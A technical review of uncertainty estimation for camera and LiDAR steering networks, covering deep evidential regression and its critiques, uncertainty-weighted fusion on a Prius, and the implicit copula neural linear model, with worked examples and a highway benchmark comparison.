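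$$E[\mu]=\gamma,\qquad \underbrace{E[\sigma^2]=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}}_{\text{aleatoric}},\qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

Suppose that the network outputs $\gamma=3°$, $\nu=4$, $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=8$. The aleatoric variance is 8/2 = 4, a standard deviation of 2°. The epistemic variance is 8/(4 × 2) = 1, a standard deviation of 1°. Averaging over all the possible means and variances gives the predictive density for the steering angle, a Student's t-distribution:

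$$p(y\mid\gamma,\nu,\alpha,\beta)=\mathrm{St}\!\left(y;\ \gamma,\ \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha},\ 2\alpha\right).$$

In the example, the Student-t distribution is centred at 3°, with a squared scale of 3.33 and six degrees of freedom. Its variance is 5, the sum of the two uncertainties, and its 95% interval is 3° ± 4.5°. It has a single peak, so, like a Gaussian, it cannot represent the left and right options at a fork as separate peaks.

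The loss consists of the negative log-likelihood of this density and a regularising term that penalises evidence for wrong predictions:

$$L=-\log p(y\mid\gamma,\nu,\alpha,\beta)+\lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha) .$$

The factor $2\nu+\alpha$ is the total evidence, 11 in the example. If the driver steers to 5°, the error is 2° and the penalty is 22λ, whereas steering to 3.1° gives an error of 0.1° and a penalty of only 1.1λ. Training therefore lowers the evidence mainly where the predictions are poor. The predicted uncertainty is too low without the penalty and too high when λ is large. Amini and colleagues list the need to tune λ as one of the method's main limitations.

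Deep Evidential Regression trained networks to fit a cubic curve on inputs between −4 and 4, and their epistemic uncertainty grew outside this range. It also tested depth estimation from photographs of rooms, where the calibration error was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for an ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. Removing the most uncertain pixels steadily lowered the average error of the rest, which is direct evidence that the uncertainty can identify errors. The network trained on rooms was also more uncertain about outdoor street scenes, but moving from rooms to streets is a much larger change than a car usually meets, so the test indicates little about rain on a familiar road. On nine standard regression datasets, the evidential network took about 1 millisecond per prediction, compared with about 3 milliseconds for five networks or five dropout passes run in parallel.

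### Fusing predictions on a full-size car

Liu, Amini and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Robust LiDAR-Based End-to-End Navigation*, installed an evidential network in a Toyota Prius. The network used a rough map for navigation and a LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, instead of a camera. They trained it on 29 kilometres of suburban driving. It ran at 11 frames per second on an embedded computer, so five copies run one after the other would make about two predictions a second.

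For every scan, the network predicts the curvature of the path at the current position and at several distances ahead. When the car arrives at a given point, it therefore has a current prediction for that point and several older ones. Liu and colleagues combine them, giving each prediction $x_j$ a weight in inverse proportion to its epistemic variance $u_j^2$:

$$\bar x=\frac{\sum_j x_j/u_j^2}{\sum_j 1/u_j^2} .$$

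For example, suppose two earlier scans predicted steering angles of 2.0° and 2.2°, each with an uncertainty of 1°. The sensor then fails, and the current prediction is 15° with an uncertainty of 5°. The weights are 1, 1 and 0.04, so the weighted average is 2.4°. A plain average would be 6.4°, and a controller that used only the latest prediction would steer to 15°. If the failed scan's uncertainty had also been 1°, the weighted average would have been 6.4° too.

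The fusion does not need calibrated uncertainties, because only their relative sizes affect the result.

The predictions $x_j$ come from a separate output trained on absolute error, with a weight of 1,000 in the total loss. The uncertainties describe the evidential layer's own estimate of the same curvature, $\gamma$, which the car does not execute.

On the test track, Liu and colleagues triggered a LiDAR failure every 50 metres. They compared the latest prediction alone, the plain average and the weighted average:

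- Without failures, both kinds of averaging steered better than the latest prediction alone.
- With failures, the plain average carried each faulty prediction forward and spread the error over several moments.
- The weighted average steered best in both conditions, because the network assigned high uncertainty to the failed scans.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the weighting significantly reduced the number of takeovers by the safety driver. The size of the reduction is uncertain because they repeated each trial only twice and mark the takeovers on route plots without giving counts in the text.

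In another test, the car started at the wrong angle to the road and had ten seconds to recover. It succeeded 89% of the time with either kind of averaging and 85% to 86% of the time without averaging. Weighting by uncertainty gave no advantage over a plain average while the sensor was working. A triggered LiDAR failure is also an unusually obvious fault. If it removes most of the laser returns, counting the returns might detect the failure just as well. The experiment did not measure how well the uncertainty ranks ordinary steering errors.

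The single peak mattered at intersections. When the researchers removed the route from the map, the car switched rapidly between left and right as it entered the intersection, then made a wide, unstable turn.

### Why the data cannot determine the split

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, objected that the method has no sound way to tell epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The recorded angles affect the likelihood only through the t-distribution, which has three parameters (centre, scale and degrees of freedom), while the network has four outputs. For a given $\alpha$, every pair of $\beta$ and $\nu$ with the same value of $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$ produces the same density. With $\gamma=3°$ and $\alpha=3$ as before, the three settings below are indistinguishable:

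| $\nu$ | $\beta$ | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance | Total evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |

All the rows assign the same probability to any given steering angle, so no amount of driving data can distinguish between them. Only the regularising term differs, and it is always lower for rows with less evidence. As $\nu$ approaches zero along this path, that term falls and the whole variance counts as epistemic, regardless of the data.

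In practice, the method still tends to give high epistemic uncertainty where training data are scarce. To find out why, Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on the cubic curve and tracked their outputs during training. The penalty pushes $\nu$ down in proportion to the current error, so $\nu$ falls fastest at points where the network is still far from the data. The errors in the first few passes through the data largely determine the final value of $\nu$. They conclude that the epistemic uncertainty measures how quickly the network converged at each point. Only relative differences are meaningful, not the values in degrees.

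For $\nu$ to signal uncertainty, training has to stop before the loss reaches its optimum. When Meinert and colleagues added a similar penalty to other densities, the optimiser soon pushed $\nu$ to practically zero everywhere, and the signal disappeared. In the evidential loss, the interaction of $\nu$ with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ slows this process.

The aleatoric estimate was also wrong. The noise in the cubic test had a constant standard deviation of 3, but the estimate varied along the curve and peaked at about 0.7. The width of the whole t-distribution was close to 3, so the predictive density could be roughly right even though its split into aleatoric and epistemic parts was wrong. Meinert and colleagues suggest using this width as the aleatoric uncertainty and $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ as an indicator of epistemic uncertainty.

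They then repeated the depth test with Amini's own code. The original epistemic uncertainty was almost the same as the width of the t-distribution, and $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ was less helpful for finding errors. They also trained a network with an ordinary Gaussian loss and used its standard deviation as the warning signal. Between 26,000 and 45,000 training steps, its calibration got worse, but it became better at separating rooms from outdoor scenes.

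This result also affects how to interpret the Prius experiment, in which Liu and colleagues compared evidential weights with equal weights but not with weights from an ordinary Gaussian layer. A Gaussian layer might have suppressed the failed scans just as well, in which case the benefit would come from weighting by uncertainty in general.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The objection applies to more than one loss function. In 2022, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman examined networks that output a distribution over distributions, as evidential networks do. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* summarises their proof as showing that minimising a loss does not reward faithful uncertainty of this kind. Informally, this is because each image comes with one recorded angle, which can be scored only against the density averaged over those distributions. *Are Uncertainty Quantification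 Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) extends the criticism to two other regression methods. Its theory does not cover Amini's loss, for which it relies on Meinert and colleagues' finding that the optimum is degenerate.

Defenders of the method mostly accept the theoretical criticism but argue that the method is useful in practice. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) cites a study in which evidential uncertainty reduced the data needed to predict molecular properties and guided a search for antibiotics. Meinert and colleagues themselves consider the method valuable when high uncertainty only leads the system to reject a prediction and hand over to a human. A steering alarm is such a case, because it needs to rank predictions correctly and use a tested threshold, but doesn't need to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty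 correctly. The argument doesn't apply to choosing where to collect more driving data, since the estimate cannot reliably show whether more data would help.

Researchers have continued to use and repair the method. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) found that the training signal vanishes where uncertainty is high, and added another regularising term. *ConfEviSurrogate* (2025), on models that replace computationally intensive simulations, adds a different regularising term, from Wu and colleagues, and then adjusts the prediction intervals with conformal prediction, which uses separate data to correct their coverage. With either repair, the data still cannot determine which row of the table is right, because correcting the total width does not determine the split. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) also uses evidential regression, and acknowledges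 that different settings with different splits can fit the data about equally well.

*Position* (2025), a critique of methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, concludes that evidential estimates depend strongly on the regularising term and are meaningful only relative to each other. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), on interpreting clicks in ranked lists, accepts the proofs but keeps the method as a heuristic. It adds a term that favours spread-out distributions and stops training early, before the uncertainty collapses. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) reports a general conclusion that evidential learning is unsuitable for proper epistemic uncertainty. It also notes that few tools exist for checking such estimates and proposes a test of "epistemic calibration" for classification, but a regression model for steering would need its own version.

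Replacing the evidential layer with an ensemble may not avoid the theoretical problem. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* includes a theorem that even correctly rewarded training on outcomes can destroy the epistemic signal in an ensemble's disagreement. Grewal and colleagues' ensembles still predicted many departures from the road, so disagreement can be a useful alarm in a particular simulator even if it is not a sound measure of what the networks have yet to learn.

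## The copula model for steering angles

The implicit copula neural linear model (IC-NLM) starts with the overall distribution of steering angles in the training data, and each image then shifts and narrows that distribution. Mixture and evidential networks instead learn the whole predictive density from the image. *Marginally-calibrated deep distributional regression* (Klein, Nott and Smith, 2019) introduced the model for regression in general, and Hoffmann and Klein applied it to PilotNet. The model aims for marginal calibration, which means that the densities, averaged over many images, should match the distribution of the angles that drivers chose. A prediction takes one pass through the network and no sampling.

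### A Bayesian last layer

A neural linear model is a network in which only the last layer is Bayesian. Let $\psi(x)$ be the features of image $x$, meaning the numbers that the last hidden layer outputs for it. The steering angle is a weighted sum of these features plus noise:

$$y=\psi(x)^{\top}\beta+\beta_0+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2).$$

The weights in $\beta$ have a posterior distribution, so the model is a Bayesian linear regression on learned features. Hoffmann and Klein use ten features, so only ten weights have a distribution, compared with about 250,000 parameters in PilotNet.

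Many neural linear models train all layers together with a likelihood-based loss. In their 2021 preprint, Hoffmann and Klein instead train the network in the usual way and only then infer the last-layer weights.

If $\Sigma$ is the posterior covariance of the weights, an ordinary neural linear model predicts the angle for a new image with variance

$$\sigma^2+\psi(x)^{\top}\Sigma\,\psi(x) ,$$

apart from uncertainty about $\beta_0$. The noise term is the same for every image. The other term is large when the image has features that were rare in training. If a feature was almost always zero, the data hardly constrain its weight, and an image that activates the feature gets a wide density. The density has a single peak under the simple priors that most such models use, which Hoffmann and Klein consider inadequate for roads with several valid manoeuvres.

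### What a copula is

A copula describes how several quantities vary together, regardless of how each one is distributed on its own. To obtain it, replace every value with its rank, so that an angle at the 97.7th percentile becomes 0.977. The ranks of any single quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their joint distribution contains only the dependence between quantities. Sklar's theorem of 1959 guarantees that every joint distribution splits into a copula $C$ and the separate distributions $F_1,\dots,F_n$:

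$$P(Y_1\le y_1,\dots,Y_n\le y_n)=C\bigl(F_1(y_1),\dots,F_n(y_n)\bigr).$$

A modeller can therefore choose the two parts independently. *Implicit Copulas* (Smith, 2021) surveys the common approach of extracting $C$ from a known multivariate distribution. A multivariate normal distribution gives the Gaussian copula, which depends only on correlations. Shifting or rescaling the normal variables leaves their ranks unchanged, so the copula contains no information about their means and variances. The IC-NLM can therefore drop the intercept $\beta_0$ and set the noise variance to 1.

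Copulas usually link different quantities, such as the returns of several shares. The copula in the IC-NLM links the steering angles of all $n$ frames in the dataset, with correlations that depend on the images. It comes from a neural linear model for an artificial variable,

$$\tilde Z_i=\psi_i^{\top}\beta+\varepsilon_i,\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,1),\qquad \beta\sim\mathcal N(0,P^{-1}),$$

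where $P^{-1}$ is the prior covariance of the weights. All frames share the same weights, so frames with similar features have correlated values of $\tilde Z$. After rescaling each value to variance 1, the correlation between frames $i$ and $j$ is

$$R_{ij}=s_i s_j\,\psi_i^{\top}P^{-1}\psi_j,\qquad s_i=\bigl(1+\psi_i^{\top}P^{-1}\psi_i\bigr)^{-1/2}.$$

Suppose two frames have identical features and $\psi^{\top}P^{-1}\psi=3$. Then $s=0.5$ for both, and their correlation is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. If their features instead have opposite signs, the correlation is −0.75.

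In *Implicit Copulas from Bayesian Regularized Regression Smoothers*, Klein and Smith (2018) built copulas of this kind from regressions on standard functions of the inputs, such as splines. Klein, Nott and Smith later replaced those functions with the features of a deep network.

### From images to densities in five steps

Hoffmann and Klein fit the model and use it for prediction as follows:

1. Estimate the overall distribution $F$ of the training angles and its density $p_Y$. They use a kernel density estimate, which puts a small normal curve on every recorded angle and averages the curves. They limit angles to ±50°, because larger ones belong to manoeuvres such as U-turns and parking.
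2. Convert every recorded angle to $z_i=\Phi^{-1}(F(y_i))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The median angle becomes 0 and the 97.7th percentile becomes 2. Whatever the shape of $F$, the converted values approximately follow a standard normal distribution.
3. Train PilotNet to predict $z$ from the image by minimising squared error.
4. Run the training images through the trained network, keep the ten features of each, and infer the posterior of $\beta$ and of the parameters in $P$.
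5. For a new image, compute a normal density for $z$ and convert it back to angles.

The final density is

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{p_Y(y)}{\phi(z)}\cdot\frac{1}{\hat s}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{z-\hat s\,\psi(x)^{\top}\hat\beta}{\hat s}\right),\qquad z=\Phi^{-1}(F(y)),$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\hat\beta$ and $\hat s$ are estimates from the posterior. On the $z$ scale, the prediction is a normal distribution with mean $\hat s\,\psi^{\top}\hat\beta$ and standard deviation $\hat s$. In degrees, it is the overall density $p_Y(y)$ multiplied by a weight. The weight is above 1 for angles that are more likely for this image than on average, and below 1 for the others.

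Training on $z$ also changes how much each error adds to the training loss. Suppose that highway steering angles follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution, with a mean absolute angle of 2°. Angles of 0°, 2.3°, 6.2° and 11.8° then become $z$ = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The conversion spreads common angles apart and squeezes rare ones together, so a small error on a straight road adds about 17 times as much to the loss as an equal error in a bend with a 12° steering angle.

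### Why the densities average to the overall distribution

Before the model learns from any angles, its predictive distribution for every image is exactly $F$, whatever the features. Let $q=\psi^{\top}P^{-1}\psi$, so that $s^2=1/(1+q)$. Under the prior, the predicted mean $s\,\psi^{\top}\beta$ has variance $s^2q=q/(1+q)$, and the noise adds $1/(1+q)$. These sum to 1, so $z$ has a standard normal distribution, which step 5 transforms into $F$.

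Once training has determined the weights, each image has its own density. These densities should average to $F$ over the images, and they do if the model fits the data well. The training values $z_i$ follow a standard normal distribution by construction. If the predicted normal densities correctly describe the values of $z$ for each kind of image, their average is also standard normal, and the corresponding densities for the angles average to $F$.

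The formula alone does not guarantee this. If $s=0.5$ for every image but all the estimated weights are zero, every density on the $z$ scale has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Their average does too, so it is half as wide as it should be. The average can also have the right variance but the wrong shape. If half of the images have a mean of −0.87 and the other half +0.87, all with $s=0.5$, the average has a variance of 0.75 + 0.25 = 1 but two humps instead of one. Both models would fit the recorded angles poorly, which would lower their likelihood.

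Hoffmann and Klein say that marginal calibration on the training data follows from the construction. Klein and colleagues are more cautious, writing that equality between the average density and $F$ "depends on the properties of the regression copula" and showing close agreement in examples rather than proving it.

Researchers also disagree about the value of marginal calibration. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, who developed a method for correcting quantiles after training, considered it too weak because it constrains only the average distribution. Klein and colleagues reply that this constraint can be demanding and that, in their experience, marginal calibration helps most when the response is skewed, heavy-tailed or bounded. Highway steering angles are a natural candidate because most are close to zero and a few are large.

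### How the size of the features sets the width

The scale term $s$ determines how narrow the density is on the $z$ scale. What follows about its effects is a derivation from the published formulas, not an experimental finding. Take a model with a single feature, a prior variance of 1 and an estimated weight of 1:

| Feature value | $q=\psi^{\top}P^{-1}\psi$ | Standard deviation $s$ | Mean $s\,\psi^{\top}\hat\beta$ |
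|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.73 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 9.95 | 99 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

The artificial variable has a noise variance of 1 for every image, while the variance that the features can explain under the prior is $q$. Once the total variance, $1 + q$, is rescaled to 1, noise accounts for 100%, 25% or 1% of it. Between the second and third rows, the mean barely changes, but the density becomes five times narrower.

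For an image whose features are all zero, the model therefore predicts the overall distribution $F$. Because highway angles cluster around zero, this distribution is concentrated around driving straight ahead. It is a sensible prediction on the roads that supplied the training data, but it would be far too narrow on a winding mountain road.

An image with large features gets a narrow density on the $z$ scale, even if it is unfamiliar. This is because $s$ depends only on the size of the features, weighted by prior variances that are the same for every image, and its formula doesn't compare the new image with the training images. In an ordinary neural linear model, by contrast, large features in an unfamiliar direction widen the density through the term $\psi^{\top}\Sigma\psi$.

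Unfamiliar road scenes can produce large or small features, depending on the trained network. Features near zero return the density to $F$, and large features narrow it on the $z$ scale, but neither effect measures how unfamiliar a scene is.

### How the conversion to degrees changes the width

A step on the $z$ scale covers few degrees where angles are common and many where they are rare. Near an angle $y$, the conversion multiplies a small width by approximately $\phi(z)/p_Y(y)$. With the Laplace distribution from before, the standard deviations in degrees are:

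| Mean on the $z$ scale | Corresponding angle | With $s=0.5$ | With $s=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1.1° | 0.17° |
| 1 | 2.3° | 1.6° | 0.31° |
| 2 | 6.2° | 2.4° | 0.47° |
| 3 | 11.8° | 3.3° | 0.66° |

At the same $s$, the density for a 12° bend is three to four times as wide as that for a straight road. Real errors also tend to be larger in bends, so this may help the model rank its errors. However, the density is wider because the predicted angle is rare, not because of anything in the particular image.

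The conversion can reverse the ranking of two images by uncertainty. When all features are zero, the density is the Laplace distribution, with a standard deviation of 2.8°. For a 12° bend with $s=0.5$, the standard deviation is 3.3°. An alarm based on the variance in degrees would therefore rate the bend as more uncertain than an image that provided no information. An alarm based on $s$ would rank them the other way round, but it would not respond to unfamiliar images with large features.

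### One peak on the z scale

Hoffmann and Klein present the copula as a way to avoid the single-peaked densities of ordinary neural linear models. The density on the $z$ scale is still normal, so it always has one peak. A second peak can appear only through the conversion to angles, and that conversion is the same for every image. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the model lacks the universal approximation property of mixture density networks, which can approximate practically any density with enough components.

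The predicted density is $p_Y(y)$ times a weight, which has at most one peak because $s$ is at most 1. In the example of the obstacle in the middle of the road, the weight's value at 0° is therefore at least as high as the lower of its values at −10° and +10°. On a highway, $p_Y$ is also much higher at 0° than at either swerve. So if the model gives the two swerves equal density, it must give a higher density to 0°, straight towards the obstacle, whatever features and weights the model uses.

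An exit from a straight highway is easier because one of the two options is close to 0°, where $F$ already peaks, and the image can raise the density on the side of the exit. This cannot produce a distinct second peak if $F$ is a Laplace distribution, but it can if $F$ has an even sharper centre and longer tails.

### Ridge and horseshoe priors

The prior for the last-layer weights limits overfitting, and it also affects the width of every density, because $P$ appears in $s$. Hoffmann and Klein compare two priors. Under the ridge prior, all ten weights share one variance:

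$$\beta_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\tau^2),\qquad q=\tau^2\sum_j\psi_j^2 .$$

Under the horseshoe prior, each weight also has its own scale $\lambda_j$:

$$\beta_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\lambda_j^2),\qquad q=\sum_j\lambda_j^2\psi_j^2 .$$

The scales $\lambda_j$ come from a half-Cauchy distribution, which puts much of its probability near zero but has a very long tail. This lets the model shrink the weights of useless features almost to zero while leaving the weights of important features large. A shared parameter $\tau$ sets the overall level of shrinkage.

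The difference between the ridge and horseshoe priors affects uncertainty when a feature is large but irrelevant to steering. Suppose an image has the feature values 1 and 10, and only the first feature affects the angle. With $\tau^2=1$, the ridge prior gives $q=101$ and $s=0.10$, so the irrelevant feature makes the density very narrow. If the horseshoe model has learned $\lambda_1^2=1$ and a $\lambda_2^2$ close to zero, $q$ is about 1 and $s$ about 0.71. This may be one reason why Hoffmann and Klein find that the horseshoe prior makes high-error predictions easier to identify.

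The horseshoe prior can shrink large weights too little, so Hoffmann and Klein suggest trying a regularised version that limits them.

### Variational inference against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The likelihood of the copula model involves the correlation matrix $R$, which has one row and one column for every frame. With 355,543 training images, storing $R$ in double precision would take about a terabyte, and computing the likelihood would also require inverting it. Klein and Smith avoid this by computing the likelihood given the weights $\beta$. The values $z_i$ are then independent, so the computing time per evaluation grows only linearly with the number of images.

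Klein and colleagues sampled the posterior with a Markov chain, a random walk through parameter values. For steering, this chain moved too slowly to give reliable results, so Hoffmann and Klein replaced it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) and developed a faster alternative based on variational inference (VI). Unlike the mean-field version, their VI does not assume that the parameters are independent. It approximates the posterior with a normal distribution whose covariance has the form

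$$\Upsilon\Upsilon^{\top}+\Delta^2,$$

where $\Upsilon$ has only three columns and $\Delta$ is diagonal. The horseshoe model has 21 parameters: ten weights, ten individual scales and the common scale. Their full covariance matrix would have 231 distinct entries, while this form needs 81 numbers.

Hoffmann and Klein measured the computing times on two 12-core processors. They used highway recordings from California, once in a manually cleaned selection and once in full:

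| Training images | Prior | HMC (hours) | VI (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43,736 | Ridge | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| 43,736 | Horseshoe | 90.4 | 4.1 |
| 355,543 | Ridge | 15.1 | 10.8 |
| 355,543 | Horseshoe | 272.5 | 26.3 |

With the horseshoe prior, VI was about 22 times as fast on the smaller set and 10 times as fast on the larger one, where it cut the time from more than 11 days to just over one day. The paper's text gives factors of 18 and 11, which do not match its table. These times exclude training the network, which took about 6.2 hours for the smaller set. With the ridge prior, VI saves only a few hours, so the main reason to use it is the time it saves with the horseshoe prior.

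The posterior means from VI and HMC agreed closely. The standard deviations agreed less well, especially with the horseshoe prior, where the HMC chain had convergence problems and so was an imperfect reference. Hoffmann and Klein accept the discrepancy because it did not noticeably change the predictive densities. This is expected because the VI version of the density formula uses only the posterior means of the parameters, and errors in their standard deviations cannot affect it.

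### The uncertainty that the density omits

The full Bayesian density would average over all plausible values of the last-layer weights. Hoffmann and Klein define it this way, but their VI estimate inserts the posterior means. Their HMC estimate averages $s$ and $s\beta$ over the samples and inserts those averages, so it also omits the spread in the predicted mean. For given prior parameters, including that spread would change the variance on the $z$ scale from $s^2$ to

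$$s^2\bigl(1+\psi^{\top}\Sigma\psi\bigr)=\frac{1+\psi^{\top}\Sigma\psi}{1+\psi^{\top}P^{-1}\psi} ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is again the posterior covariance of the weights.

The missing term is negligible for images similar to those in the training set. Dividing $z_i$ by $s_i$ turns the model into an ordinary linear regression with ten weights. In such a regression, the average of $\psi_i^{\top}\Sigma\psi_i$ over the training images is at most the number of weights divided by the number of images, which is 10/43,736, or about 0.0002, for the smaller set.

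The term can be decisive for unfamiliar images. If an image activates a combination of features that never occurred in training, the data provide no information about the corresponding weights, and under a ridge prior their posterior covariance in that direction equals the prior covariance. If $q=99$, the full formula gives a variance of 100/100 = 1, and the density returns to $F$. The simplified formula gives a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1. Restoring the term would require the posterior covariance, which VI approximates least accurately, but it would add little computation for ten weights.

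Even the full formula would account for uncertainty only in the last layer. The layers that extract the features stay fixed, as in the CARLA networks of Michelmore and colleagues, so the density leaves out uncertainty about the features. Hoffmann and Klein say that the information lost by ignoring this uncertainty needs further research, and suggest a fully Bayesian network by Tran and colleagues as a possible starting point.

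The overall distribution $F$ is also fixed once estimated. This matters little in the centre, where there are thousands of recorded angles, more in the tails, where the estimate depends on a few sharp turns, and most under distribution shift. Hoffmann and Klein state that the model is not designed for prediction outside the training distribution, because $F$ influences every density. They therefore use the larger dataset, whose training and validation parts differ, mainly to compare computing times.

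### Tests outside driving and later versions

Klein and colleagues first tested the model on Boston house prices (506 cases) and cholesterol levels (1,044 cases). The table gives the logarithmic scores on data not used for training, where lower is better:

| Model | House prices | Cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| Network with constant Gaussian noise | 2.84 | 5.14 |
| The same network, recalibrated | 2.61 | 5.09 |
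| Mixture density network | 2.61 | 5.19 |
| Copula model, ridge prior | 2.71 | 5.05 |
| Copula model, horseshoe prior | 2.56 | 5.07 |

These figures only weakly support the paper's claim that the copula model is clearly more accurate than the recalibrated network. The horseshoe version leads by 0.05 and 0.02, no more than about one standard error, and the ridge version is worse on house prices.

A larger experiment gives better evidence for coverage. Klein and colleagues simulated 10,000 time series from a model of blowfly populations and trained networks to recover the model's six parameters from each series. The 95% intervals from an ordinary network contained the true value 62% to 95% of the time, depending on the parameter. With the copula, coverage ranged from 75% to 96% and was at least as close to 95% as the ordinary network's for every parameter. The training and test series came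 from the same simulator, so the experiment did not test the copula model under distribution shift.

A related model could loosen the link between feature size and width. Smith and Klein (2019), in *Bayesian Inference for Regression Copulas*, let the noise variance $\sigma_i^2$ depend on the inputs, which changes the scale term to

$$s_i=\bigl(\sigma_i^2+\psi_i^{\top}P^{-1}\psi_i\bigr)^{-1/2}$$

and the standard deviation on the $z$ scale to $s_i\sigma_i$. With $q=99$, a noise variance of 1 still gives 0.1, but a noise variance of 33 gives 0.5, so an image with large features can have a wide density. In simulations, this version produced more accurate density forecasts than the earlier copula with constant noise. Smith and Klein applied it to 87,648 half-hourly electricity prices, using standard mathematical functions of time and demand as features. A version for steering would have to learn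 the noise variance from images, and for an unfamiliar image it would have to extrapolate that variance, as a Gaussian output layer does.

Klein, Smith and Nott extended the deep version to time series in 2021. They forecast electricity prices with recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. Hoffmann and Klein note that the IC-NLM also works unchanged on networks that take short video sequences as input, as long as the output layer is dense. For a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, one can replace the final block with a dense layer during fine-tuning. Video could help the network extract better features, but the density would still have a single peak on the $z$ scale and be converted to angles in the same fixed way.

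## The highway benchmark: calibration against detection of large errors

In the main driving test, the IC-NLM had the best marginal calibration, but the variance of a mixture density network followed the size of the steering errors more closely. Hoffmann and Klein examined both properties on the same highway frames, so their results show how much a model's calibration can differ in practice from its ability to detect errors.

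### Forty minutes of cleaned highway driving

The frames come from comma2k19, a public dataset with more than 33 hours of video from Californian highways. Lane markings on these roads are clearly visible, so they are a good guide for a steering network. Hoffmann and Klein reviewed a fifth of the data by hand and removed erratic driving and lane changes. This left 43,736 frames for training and 10,472 for validation.

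The full dataset has 510,929 frames, or about 4.3 per second of video. If "a fifth" refers to frames, the cleaning removed almost half of the 102,000 inspected frames. Such cleaning is usual, because a network should not learn to swerve, but it also makes the test easier by removing many of the moments when a warning would be most useful. At 4.3 frames per second, the validation set covers only about 40 minutes of driving.

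The comparison included six kinds of model, all but the first of them versions of PilotNet:

- a model that always drives straight ahead, whatever the image
- a plain network, trained on the recorded angles, that outputs one angle
- the IC-NLM with the ridge prior
- the IC-NLM with the horseshoe prior
- Monte Carlo dropout with 1,000 random masks per image
- a mixture density network with 50 Gaussian components

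### A model that ignores the road

The table gives the accuracy on the validation frames. The IC-NLM results are for the versions fitted with variational inference, which hardly differ from those fitted with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The last column is calculated from the percentages within 5°.

| Model | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Within 0.5° | Within 5° | Frames off by 5° or more |
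|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always straight | 2.16° | 14.61 | 33.08% | 93.21% | 711 |
| Plain network | 1.42° | 6.43 | 29.26% | 98.19% | 190 |
| IC-NLM, ridge | 1.34° | 6.28 | 32.16% | 98.08% | 201 |
| IC-NLM, horseshoe | 1.29° | 5.66 | 33.51% | 98.21% | 187 |
| Mixture network | 1.36° | 6.63 | 30.37% | 98.16% | 193 |
| Dropout | 1.41° | 6.35 | 29.38% | 98.37% | 171 |

A model that ignores the image comes within half a degree of the driver's steering angle more often than the plain network, dropout, the mixture network or the ridge IC-NLM. The horseshoe IC-NLM does better, but by only 45 frames. On a straight highway the correct angle is close to zero, so most frames hardly test whether a model can use the image. In the other frames, the networks make roughly three quarters fewer errors of 5° or more than the model that ignores the image.

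The IC-NLM's strength at the half-degree mark fits its training loss, which gives extra weight to small errors on straight roads.

The models' ranking depends on the measure. The horseshoe IC-NLM has the lowest average errors, but dropout has the fewest large ones. The mixture network has a lower mean absolute error than dropout but a higher mean squared error, which suggests a few very large errors. These differences are small, and the table gives one value per model, with no spread over repeated training runs. Neighbouring video frames are also very similar. If each large error lasted three seconds, the horseshoe model's 187 frames would come from only about 14 stretches of road, and dropout's lead of 16 frames could come from just one or two.

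No model drove a car in this benchmark. *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, a 2022 work on testing driving networks in CARLA, cites research by Codevilla and colleagues in which offline metrics correlated poorly with driving quality. The always-straight model is an extreme case because it scores well at half a degree but would leave the road at the first bend. Aich and colleagues tested a partial remedy, their uncertainty-weighted error, in simulation and on a small physical vehicle.

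### Different winners for calibration and error

Hoffmann and Klein report the results on uncertainty as plots, which they describe as follows:

| Property | IC-NLM, ridge | IC-NLM, horseshoe | Mixture network | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal calibration | Among the two best | Among the two best | Not calibrated | Not calibrated |
| Coverage of intervals | Most accurate | Close to the best | Close to the best | Unreliable |
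| Relation between variance and error | Hardly any | Second best | Clearest | Hardly any |

The ridge IC-NLM's prediction intervals had the most accurate coverage, but its variance was almost useless for telling good predictions from bad ones. The constant-width model described earlier has the same combination in theory, and here it occurred in a trained steering network on real footage.

The test of marginal calibration favours the IC-NLM because its densities all start from the overall distribution of the training angles. The validation angles come from the same cleaned footage, so their distribution should be similar. The result confirms that the construction works on new frames of the same kind.

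Probabilistic calibration is harder to achieve, and no model was fully calibrated in this sense. The IC-NLM was relatively well calibrated at the lower confidence levels. But an alarm for large errors depends more on the high levels, because a 50% interval can have perfect coverage even when the tails of the density are far too thin.

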